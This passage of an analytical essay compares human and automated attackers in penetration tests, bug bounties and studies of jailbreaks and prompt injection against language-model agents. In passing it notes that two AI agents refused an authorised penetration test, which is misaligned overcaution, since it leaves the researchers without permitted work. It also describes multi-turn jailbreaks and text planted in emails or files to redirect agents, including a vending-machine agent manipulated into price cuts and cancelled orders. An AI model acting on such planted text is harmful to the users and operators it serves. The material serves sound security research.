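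Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) directly compared people with AI agents in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in live use. Each professional had access for four days and could work actively for up to ten hours.

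The researchers also built an agent called ARTEMIS. One language model plans the attack and gives tasks to other models, several of which can work at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each vulnerability before submitting it. Two versions of ARTEMIS, using different models, each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

The ten professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, and each made between three and 13 valid reports. The better version of ARTEMIS made nine valid reports and the other made six. Lin and colleagues scored every vulnerability for severity and technical difficulty, and the better version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third if they had counted only valid reports.

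Severity is easier to compare here than on OpenMRS because the researchers rated the professionals' and ARTEMIS's finds on the same scale. They rated five of the nine valid finds from the better version of ARTEMIS critical, and its total severity score was higher than all but one professional's. The professionals' and ARTEMIS's own ratings were less reliable. One professional rated a directory exposing 27,000 users' details as informational, and the researchers raised it to critical. ARTEMIS rated access to a room-monitoring system as high, and the researchers lowered it to low.

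Existing agents did worse. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent, a research agent, mostly reported the sort of vulnerability a scanner would find, and Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. Two other agents refused the task and another stalled early. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent. When an agent misses a vulnerability, the same model may therefore be able to find it with better software around it.

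### What each side missed

ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. Of the professionals' 71 reports, one was wrong and one was a duplicate. Of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS, six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS concluded that a default password had worked because the server sent back a normal response. The server had returned it to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen.

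ARTEMIS also missed one of the most serious vulnerabilities on the network because it lacked a browser. Eight of the ten professionals found they could control Windows machines through a remote console that required no password. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with the graphical interface. It reported some minor configuration problems on the console and moved on.

On another machine, text commands were an advantage. Six professionals had broken into a server's management page, but none got into an older server with the same weakness because modern browsers refused to open its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. ARTEMIS also followed up leads more reliably. One of the best professionals noticed a promising-looking directory server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could assign another model to a lead as soon as it appeared. These differences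 came from the interface each side used and how many things it could do at once, and had little to do with human insight into what a system is for.

Most of the vulnerabilities the professionals found were also easy to detect. Lin and colleagues rated how hard each one was to detect on a ten-point scale, where two means that a vulnerability scanner can detect it. Of the professionals' 69 valid reports, 42 scored one or two, and only one report scored above four. Many of the reports involved default passwords or outdated software. The professionals used scanners themselves, so the study compares agents with people who have tools. The strongest testers checked the scanners' output by hand, while the weaker ones relied on it too much.

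The professionals also differed widely in what they found. Most found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Judging by the titles, at least four of the nine valid finds from the better ARTEMIS version have no obvious counterpart in the professionals' reports, including a weakness in the network's name servers and a file server that was hosting malware. But an eleventh professional would probably also have found something new.

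Lin and colleagues chose four vulnerabilities that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then tested whether the agent could find them with hints. They gave it hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours at each level, and it found all four at least once. ARTEMIS needed only a slight hint to find a mail server that let anyone send messages in the university's name, but it needed the most detailed hint to find a database flaw on a login page. The researchers conclude that the agent mainly struggled to spot the pattern of a vulnerability, since it could carry out the attack once it was told what to look for.

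This shows that ARTEMIS was technically able to carry out the attacks in the four cases it missed. But it does not show that ARTEMIS would have succeeded alone with more time, because a detailed hint supplies the step that the agent had failed to take.

The study has other limits. Ten people and one network are too few for a useful statistical test, and most penetration tests last longer than this one did, usually one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. The researchers say in an appendix that they designed a second version of the agent's software after analysing how one of the best professionals had worked, so its success may be partly due to a person who had already tested the same network. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what later agents would miss.

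## What bug bounty reports show

Bug bounty records should be a good place to look for failures that people find and automated testing misses. The programmes run for years, attract hundreds of people and cover software that its makers also test heavily, whereas penetration tests usually last for days and involve a few people. But the company that runs a programme decides which reports to pay for, and its rules can create differences unrelated to how people and machines search.

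### What a programme pays for

The March 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* limits payment to the first usable report of a bug that Google did not already know about. Google is also unlikely to pay if it would have fixed the bug without the report. Every paid report therefore describes something that Google's own testing had missed or not yet reached. This would be true even if outsiders and insiders searched in the same way.

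Suppose a company's staff and tools find 100 bugs, and outsiders report 50, including ten the company already knew about. Together they have found 140 distinct bugs, and both groups found ten of those, or about 7%. If the company pays only for the 40 new ones, none of the paid reports will match a bug it had already found. Paid reports therefore can't be used to measure how often insiders and outsiders find the same bug.

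Google is very unlikely to pay outsiders for bugs they find by fuzzing code less than a week old, because it says its own fuzzers have often found the same bugs. This suggests indirectly that similar tools running on the same new code find many of the same bugs. The rule also keeps these matches out of the paid reports.

The rule also shows that some bounty hunters run fuzzers, and Google accepts a fuzzer's output as part of a basic report. Companies, meanwhile, employ people to look for bugs. Comparing bugs reported by outsiders with those found within the company is therefore a poor way to compare people with automated testing.

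Bug bounties pay more for severe bugs. Browsers run a website's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, to limit the damage a malicious site can do. Under Chrome's 2025 rules, a working attack that ran code outside the sandbox could earn up to $250,000, while a bug that let a site imitate part of the browser's interface could earn at most $10,000. A hunter who can find both kinds of bug therefore has good reason to look for ways out of the sandbox.

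A change in the rules can also remove a type of bug from the records. Starting with Chrome 128, Google stopped treating memory errors as security issues if MiraclePtr, one of the browser's built-in protections, covers them. Paid reports of those errors would have stopped even if people were still just as able to find them.

### Two browsers before language models

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid 501 bounties for Chrome, worth about $580,000, and Mozilla paid 190 for Firefox, worth about $570,000. Reports from the programmes accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

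Outsiders supplied about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that two companies with their own security staff went on to fix. These shares are more informative than the fact that the reports were new, because Google's rules guarantee that a paid report is new but not that there will be many.

Much of this contribution may come from the number of people searching. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports from the same study that Google paid 371 bounties for bugs in stable releases of Chrome, and that its most prolific internal researcher found 263 vulnerabilities. One employee therefore found about 70% as many as all the paid outsiders together. Neither figure separates bugs found by reading code from those found by running a fuzzer.

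Google and Mozilla had also each hired at least three people who had done well in their programmes. After that, any bugs these people found would count as internal finds, even if their methods hadn't changed. A comparison of internal and external finds over time would therefore attribute some of the outsiders' skill to internal staff.

The study is less helpful on severity. Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to a difference in the browsers' architecture. If that is right, the same programming mistake could be critical in one browser and less serious in the other, whoever found it. A higher share of severe bugs among outside reports would also be hard to interpret, because outsiders know which bugs pay best.

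### When Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in the programme that covers its online services. The maximum for a bug in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum for its least sensitive systems stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used the change to measure how hunters respond to higher rewards. Their data came from Google's internal records and covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 hunters over the two years to December 2024.

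After the reward increase, Google received three more reports a month on the most sensitive systems. Reports that its reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and vulnerabilities rated high or critical rose from 9.9 to 15.3. No type of bug increased significantly in two other Google programmes that kept their rewards the same.

The researchers also calculated elasticities, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. For exceptional reports, the average payment rose by 157% and the number of bugs by 211%, an elasticity of 1.34. For high and critical vulnerabilities, the payment rose by 230% and the number by only 55%, an elasticity of 0.24. The monthly counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first elasticity runs from 0.36 to 5.39. Still, the mix of targets changed clearly, while the change in the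 mix of severity ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Higher payments seem to have affected where hunters looked more than how severe their finds were.

The number of new hunters joining each month hardly changed. The extra finds came from a small group of very productive newcomers and from returning hunters, whose share of exceptional reports and of bugs in the most sensitive systems rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that some professional hunters may always have been able to find such bugs but had not thought them worth the effort. If so, anyone who compared outside reports with a tool's output in early 2024 could have wrongly concluded that hunters were unable to find these bugs, when the rewards were too low for them to try.

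The researchers could not rule out other causes outside Google's programmes. They ended the main analysis at the close of 2024 to avoid the effects of AI tools spreading among hunters, so their figures are some of the last to reflect mostly human effort, along with any scripted tools the hunters used.

Wang and colleagues think most participants are non-professionals who come across a bug while using a Google product for something else, and that higher rewards make little difference to them. This fits the earlier finding that most people who earned a bounty for Chrome or Firefox earned only one. Finding bugs this way may be a real difference between people and tools, because a user with a task to finish can notice that something has gone wrong without setting out to test the product. But the researchers inferred that this group exists from the pattern of reports and did not ask hunters how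 they found their bugs.

The finding that outsiders make a large contribution is therefore the one least affected by selection. Differences in severity and type are much less certain, because a company can change both by changing what it pays for. More people searching for longer would be enough to explain the large contribution, so the older bounty records are compatible with a difference in degree rather than in kind.

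### Model-driven tools on code that people had already searched

Firefox's source code is public, and Mozilla has paid outsiders to find bugs in it for well over a decade. If a bug that only people report is evidence of a special human ability, a bug that only a machine reports in such heavily searched code should count as evidence of a special machine ability.

In early 2026, Mozilla and Anthropic began to search Firefox for security bugs with language models. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes a Mozilla announcement that credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with 271 in Firefox 150. The better model was probably not the only reason for the increase, because after the first batch of bugs Mozilla had also built its own software to run the search.

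According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), engineers gave the model part of the code, told it that the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. The software ran the test and discarded claims that it could not reproduce. People still helped choose which files to search.

Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423.

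| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other language models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | about 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

Model-driven tools found about four in five of these bugs. Of the 271 in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means an attacker could trigger the bug through a user's normal activity, such as visiting a web page. Mozilla generally assigns this rating based on crash symptoms, without building a working attack, and most such bugs are not enough on their own to take over the browser. Mozilla gives no matching breakdown for the 41 outside reports, so the April figures don't show whether people or models found the more severe bugs.

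Mozilla published details of 12 bugs, chosen somewhat arbitrarily. Two of them had been in the code for 15 and 20 years. Another involved a web table with a setting that makes a cell extend over all the remaining rows. If the table had more than 65,535 rows, the row count overflowed the space Firefox had set aside for it. Fuzzers missed this bug for years because they were unlikely to combine that setting with so many rows. They could have detected the resulting memory error if they had, so this is a difference in degree rather than kind.

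One of the 12 is closer to the design flaws that Kupsch and Miller thought tools would struggle with. An attacker who had already taken over a sandboxed process could use it to send any wallpaper image to Firefox's most privileged process, which would decode it. Decoding a normal image causes no crash, but the privileged process is handling untrusted data, so a flaw in the image decoder could let the attacker out of the sandbox. Mozilla says that finding this took reasoning about trust that is difficult to automate.

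The models also tried an approach that people had already used. Several outside researchers had escaped the sandbox through prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters the shared objects that other JavaScript code is built on. Mozilla responded by freezing those objects so that nobody could alter them. Its logs record many similar attempts by the models, all of which failed because of this change. The models may have learned the approach from what people had published.

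Outsiders kept reporting bugs. Mozilla fixed 41 outside reports in April, more than its total fixes in a typical month of 2025. But some of those reports may have reached Mozilla before the model searched the relevant code, and some of the bug hunters may have been using models themselves. So the April figures don't show how much a person could still find by hand after a thorough automated search.

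Microsoft had a similar experience with SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within organisations. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a recording and slides from an internal meeting in May. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 SharePoint bugs that Microsoft rated critical and 141 that it rated important, and about 300 moderate ones were waiting for attention. The engineering manager Hans Andersen told colleagues that the bugs were "not profound and exotic, but they're real", and that many were exploitable.

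Andersen's description suggests that people had missed many ordinary flaws. But SharePoint is weaker evidence than Firefox, because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Outside hunters usually have to attack the finished product, while Microsoft's engineers could presumably let Mythos read the code. Some of the difference may therefore be due to access to the code.

Microsoft planned to fix critical bugs first, then important ones, then moderate ones. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, told Dudley and Burke that Microsoft may be underestimating the danger by using this order, because an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into a severe one and Mythos can find such chains. Microsoft replied that it has long considered chaining in its assessments. Mythos's ability to build chains weakens one of Sprague's examples of what people do better than AI.

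Figures for confirmed bugs leave out the work of rejecting wrong reports. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. Requiring a test case that runs removed much of this problem. More than 100 people still contributed code to the effort, which included building the search system and writing and reviewing fixes. Severity ratings also need checking, because some Mythos bugs have been rated too high.

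Even in 2023 and 2024, most of the reports people sent to Google's programmes did not lead to a bug for its product teams to fix, according to Wang and colleagues. A fair comparison of people and models would need to include how many reports from each someone had to read, as well as how many proved correct.

### How programmes changed in 2026

Language models made it easy to write a plausible bug report, and several companies changed their programmes in response. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had accepted reports on shared software, stopped taking new reports because of the number of AI-assisted submissions, according to SecurityWeek. In July, GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

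In October, Google went further and temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had already warned in March about invented bugs and reports of trivial problems (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

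The pause will also make it harder to study the effect of AI on bounties. The open-source programme was one of the two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, and they recommended repeating their analysis now that hunters use AI. Anyone who does so will have a gap in the data from late 2026.

Google also raised its top reward for phones to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes over a Pixel and its security chip without any action by the owner and keeps control afterwards. It adjusted what it pays for simpler reports too. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* describes the revised programmes as targeting classes of vulnerability that automated tools struggle to detect. SecurityWeek reports that Google expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025, although individual payments might fall.

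If Google pays hunters to look for bugs its tools miss, more of their reports will describe such bugs, even if people's abilities have not changed. A researcher who later compared those reports with a tool's output would find different types of bugs, partly because of Google's rules. The old rule about fuzzing new code had the same effect on a smaller scale.

Severity figures are also hard to compare across 2026. In March, Mozilla restricted its highest rewards for sandbox escapes to attacks that take over the browser's most privileged process, according to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). Mozilla planned to move Firefox's graphics code into its own sandbox, and it stopped counting bugs there as full escapes. If two hunters reported the same sort of graphics bug, one before the change and one after, only the first report would appear as a sandbox escape.

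*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) takes an economic view of these changes, arguing that programmes have a growing incentive to separate reports that save their engineers work from those that merely suggest a possible bug. It predicts that unverified reports will become cheap, while verified reports that help with a fix will earn a premium. If so, hunters' rewards will depend more on the checking they do after a tool suggests a possible bug. Payouts could then grow even if AI did most of the searching, although Sprague takes their growth as a sign that AI is not displacing people.

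A bug hunter may need to contribute little. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, the journalist Greg Otto (2026) describes finding a flaw in a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 active installations. Otto had no coding experience and used two free language models. One of them, Gemini, suggested looking at WordPress add-ons, particularly those that manage files. Otto picked one, followed the AI's instructions about what to search for in the code, and tested and reported the flaw. The process took six hours, and a security company's programme confirmed the flaw within a day.

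The flaw was cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into making a change the user did not intend. It is a well-known type, and Otto did not expect it to have major consequences. A database that credits the report to Otto would count it as a human find, even though a model had narrowed down where to look and told Otto what to look for. The disclosure rule that curl adopted in 2025 would record that AI was involved, but it would group Otto's report with one from an agent that found a bug unaided and one from an expert who asked a model a single question.

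## People against automated attackers on language models

Bug bounty records leave out the searches that found nothing, and they seldom show how much of the work a machine did. Studies of attacks on language models can provide better evidence, because researchers can log every attempt and give people and automated attackers the same targets. Four such comparisons appeared between 2024 and 2026. People did better in two, and automated attackers did better in the other two. Much of this disagreement arises because people and automated attackers rarely had the same number of attempts or the same information, and because the researchers did not always count success the same way for both.

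### Several turns against one

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human attackers with six automated attacks against four jailbreak defences. Each defence modified the same small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, to better refuse harmful requests. The attackers tried to get the modified models to answer 240 harmful requests taken from HarmBench, a public collection for testing defences. The table gives the share of requests for which they succeeded.

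| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The combined figure counts a request if any of the six attacks worked on it. Li and colleagues summarise their result as more than 70% success for people against defences with previously reported single-digit rates. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but people reached only 51.7% against RR, and the automated attacks together succeeded on most requests against DERTA. The automated results for CYGNET come from the paper that introduced it, which used a different set-up, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result. LAT is therefore the only defence that fits the summary and was tested against both people and automated attacks in the same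 study.

People could hold a conversation with the model and adjust to each reply, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues wanted to test this difference, arguing that real users hold conversations, so a defence tested only against single messages has not been tested against a realistic attacker. But the study cannot separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns. A multi-turn automated attack already existed, but the researchers left it out because its developers had not yet released the code.

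People had other advantages too. Up to three of them worked independently on each request, for up to 30 minutes each. A second person started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Most had tested at least three leading models before release. The automated attacks ran on their default settings, without tuning for the defence they faced. However, two of the six automated attacks could use the model's internal workings, which people could not see.

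A tool that sends only one message cannot find a failure that takes a conversation to produce, so for these six tools, such failures differ in kind from the ones they can find. This limit comes from how the researchers set up the tools, and an automated attacker that can hold a conversation does not have it.

Two other results are harder to explain by skill alone. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, yet people broke CYGNET more often than RR. Some categories of request, such as harassment and bullying, were also harder for the automated attacks than for people. If people had only been better at the same kind of attack, they should have had higher success rates against every defence and in every category, with the defences and categories in roughly the same order. The change in order suggests that people and automated attacks exploited different weaknesses, but the evidence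 is weak because the conversations could also have caused the change and the automated results for CYGNET come from elsewhere.

The team also tested a defence that tries to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model. People recovered the knowledge on 51.2% of 43 questions, and the six automated attacks together recovered it on 25.6%. Li and colleagues dropped the 30-minute limit for people because it had proved too short for those without training in the field, but they did not give the automated attacks a similar extension. The human testers spent 240 hours in total.

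### Users who chose their own method

Automated attackers succeeded more often than people on Crucible, Dreadnode's practice platform. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They report success rates of 69.5% for automated attempts and 47.6% for manual ones.

Mulla and colleagues calculated these success rates by counting each combination of a user and a challenge once, as a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Users could make unlimited attempts, and the median user made 18 while the most active made 37,698. A script can easily send thousands of messages, so the success rate for automation reflects persistence as well as the quality of its attacks.

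Users wrote and ran the scripts behind the automated attacks. They used some automation in 347 combinations, about 5% of the total. Of these, 160 were automated throughout, with a 76.9% success rate, and 187 also involved manual work, with a 63.1% success rate. Mulla and colleagues counted both groups as automated, so more than half of the "automated" results include manual work. The lower rate for mixed approaches does not show that manual work did harm, because users may well have turned to scripts when a challenge had proved too hard to solve by hand.

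The most serious problem with the comparison is that users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program to attack a model is probably more skilled and more determined than someone trying the platform out of curiosity. About 41% of users never solved a challenge, and the median user tried only two. Part of the gap between 69.5% and 47.6% is therefore probably due to differences between committed and casual users. Bias may also run the other way, because a user who solves an easy challenge in a few messages has no reason to write a script, and that success counts as manual.

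The researchers had to infer each user's method from the logs. They began with simple rules that classed sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. A user who gave up after five messages therefore counted as a manual failure. A statistical classifier and two language models helped sort the less obvious sessions, but the language models' results differed considerably. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions automated, while GPT-4o labelled 881. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably classified some manual sessions as automated.

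Automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual ones on most of the 30 challenges. They did best on challenges that required working systematically through many possibilities or matching a pattern. Manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning or a new approach. In some of these, users who succeeded by hand did so 5.2 times faster than those who used automation.

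Insight may explain less of this speed advantage than it seems to. Mulla and colleagues timed each user from first attempt to solution, including breaks. If a user tried a few messages, stopped to write a script and then solved the challenge, the programming time counted toward the automated solution's time. Someone who guessed correctly in the meantime would look much faster, even if the script needed only seconds to find the answer.

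### A crowd against a single run

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested people and an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wanted to show that published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. They broke 12 defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero.

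The team ran an online contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Each of the 29 scenarios paired a defence with a language model acting as an agent, and the attacker had to plant text that would make the agent carry out a harmful task. The automated attack used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another model to score the results, then carried the more promising ones into the next round. It could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.

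At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three people attempted all 29, so only they can be compared with the search individually. The best of them succeeded in about 22 (75%), and the other two did worse than the search.

A crowd of weak attackers can get a perfect score when their results are pooled. Suppose 200 people each try every scenario, and each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one person breaks a given scenario is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or 99.8%, and the chance that the crowd breaks all 29 is about 94%. An automated search with a 69% success rate would score lower than the crowd, even though it is far better than any one person in it.

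Several hundred people may have tried some of the scenarios in the real contest, and most individual submissions failed. On agents with a defence called MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. The contest therefore produced a perfect pooled score despite very low success rates per submission. A developer worried about the whole internet attacking a product should care about the pooled score, but it is a poor measure of whether a person is a better attacker than a machine.

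The search ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs, and they expect that several independent runs would do significantly better. How much better depends on the nine scenarios it missed. If each run had the same 69% chance in every scenario, five runs would have a 92% chance of breaking all 29. But if the search could never break those nine, its score would stay at 69% however many times it ran.

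The truth probably lies between these extremes. In a larger set of tests, the same search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the defence, but against GPT-5 Mini in only 47% to 81%. Its chance of success varied with the target, so five runs would probably achieve less than the simple calculation suggests. Nasr and colleagues do not report repeated runs on the nine missed scenarios, so it is unclear whether the search was unlucky or unable to succeed on them.

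Comparing the search with one person at a time removes the effect of pooling, but the result is still fragile. The best participant was ahead by about two scenarios. That participant was the best of three, and the best of three runs of the search would probably also have scored above 69%. People who completed all 29 scenarios were presumably among the keener contestants, so a typical participant might have done worse. Those who completed them also spread their effort unevenly, and Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

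The 29 scenarios also overlap, because the contest used one task for each defence and repeated it on several models. A participant who broke one model could try the same attack on the next, so one attack might account for several successes.

People had less information than the search. The contest hid the models' names, and participants did not know that some models had defences. When a defence filtered suspicious text, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether the attempts were getting closer to passing.

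The contest's prizes may also have diverted some human effort. Shorter attacks earned more points, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Participants who had already broken a scenario therefore had good reason to keep working on it, even though further successes there would add nothing to the pooled score. The researchers did judge people and the search by the same criterion, counting an attack as successful if it achieved the harmful task, although the contest had also required the agent to finish its original task.

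Nasr and colleagues found people more efficient too, with the best participant using as few as 50 queries. That number is small partly because it leaves out hundreds of other people's unsuccessful queries to the same targets, whereas the automated search's total includes all its failures.

### An attacker trained against its targets

Nasr and colleagues' search used a general-purpose language model instructed to attack. GPT-Red instead learned to attack through practice. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, against a group of other models, which Wallace and colleagues call defenders.

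In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, some context (usually including the user's latest message) and something it may alter, such as an email or a file the defender will read. It tests and revises its attack until it settles on a version or runs out of time, and only the final version counts. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach. The defender can't do well by refusing to act, because its reward also depends on finishing the user's original task.

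OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. OpenAI built its own replica of the contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the models in the original. None of the scenarios or goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

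OpenAI doesn't make clear what the human figure is an average of. Its announcement describes both numbers as shares of scenarios, while the technical paper calls them average attack success rates. The contest's results help narrow the possibilities.

The 13% cannot be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, because that share was at least 35% for every model, including GPT-5.1. It was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, which participants broke in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 13% is also unlikely to be the share of all attempts that worked, because Dziemian and colleagues found that this ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models, and OpenAI's models were among the more robust.

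The human figure is more likely to be an average over individual attacks that people submitted, or over those that the organisers kept. Wallace and colleagues write that they removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one, which fits this reading. If this reading is right, the figure reflects the quality of a typical human attack and may include attacks that people developed against other models.

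The human success rate depends heavily on whether results are averaged or pooled. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but the participants together broke 35% of the scenarios. The pooled human result for GPT-5.1 would similarly be well above 13%, although it might still be below GPT-Red's 84%. Nasr and colleagues' 100% counts the best result anyone achieved in each scenario, while OpenAI's 13% appears to average good attacks with bad ones. The difference between these figures therefore does not show that people became worse attackers in the months between the two contests.

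Both the human attackers and GPT-Red had some feedback. Contest participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded to each attempt. They could make as many attempts as they liked before asking for a verdict. GPT-Red could also test its drafts on GPT-5.1. In training, it had often received more detailed feedback than people did, including comments from models acting as judges and the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words.

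GPT-Red was probably also better prepared for its target than the human participants were. It had trained against several of OpenAI's earlier models, which may have included GPT-5.1 or close relatives. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and the contest included GPT-5.1 only in its final wave. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no sign of the harmful action in the agent's final answer. The rates are comparable only if OpenAI's replica enforced this rule as strictly as the contest did.

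A further test by OpenAI helps explain the difference. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack and could not test it. It did considerably better with access to the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-5.5 improved without any change to the model, which shows how much an attacker's score depends on being able to test and revise. A comparison that gives only one side that opportunity would be a poor measure of their relative ability.

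OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its objectives, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that GPT-Red's attacks work outside test scenarios. But OpenAI's researchers came up with the objectives, so GPT-Red did not have to work out what might go wrong with a vending machine.

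### New attacks and old ones

Success rates alone cannot show whether people and machines find different types of failure, because two attackers can have the same rate and use quite different attacks. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. A year later, Nasr and colleagues had a similar impression of their own search. It tried a wide variety of approaches, but they noticed no completely new strategy absent from the research literature and the internet. They call this a judgement "at a glance" and did not compare the strategies systematically.

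People also often reuse strategies. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts of 464 people in their contest by strategy, then checked the results by hand. They found 27 strategies, some of which overlapped. Two of the three most successful had been widely discussed in earlier research. If creativity requires a strategy that nobody has described before, most human attacks would not count as creative either.

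OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack. The attack is a form of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues are more cautious in a footnote, where they say that the attack was "independently novel" when they discovered it and that another research team found it at about the same time.

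Records of human contests suggest that people were using this broad class of attack well before OpenAI trained GPT-Red's precursors, which it did over roughly the six months before July 2026. A class with the same name had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the late 2025 contest, where people used it in 13,878 submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. One of the common strategies it lists matches OpenAI's description under a different name.

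GPT-Red's versions may still contain something new, since a broad label can cover attacks that differ in important details. OpenAI's researchers may also not have known what contestants were doing. But the discovery is better evidence that people and machines converge on the same weaknesses than that machines find a type of attack that people miss. Even this conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because the model from which OpenAI built that early version may have been trained on descriptions of such attacks.

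The late 2025 contest also bears on Sprague's argument that large numbers of people supply a variety that models lack. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest family contained 63 attacks, all from one participant. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three families in their list also came from a single person. A contest with hundreds of entrants may therefore do well mainly because it attracts a few unusually inventive people. An organisation that hired three or four testers could easily miss such people.

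### Degree and kind

When someone has already set the goal and the test for success, the four comparisons mostly support a difference in degree. Whether people or automated attackers did better depended on the number of turns, the number of attackers and how researchers counted success. None of these factors depends on an ability that only people have. The best candidates for a difference in kind are the nine scenarios in which people succeeded and Nasr and colleagues' search did not. Repeated runs on those nine would test this directly.

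The studies used different targets and measures, so their results do not show a trend from human to machine superiority. They do show that a 2024 result is a poor guide to what automation can do now. Li and colleagues' automated attacks could not hold a conversation, whereas GPT-Red can test an attack repeatedly and revise it based on how the target responds.

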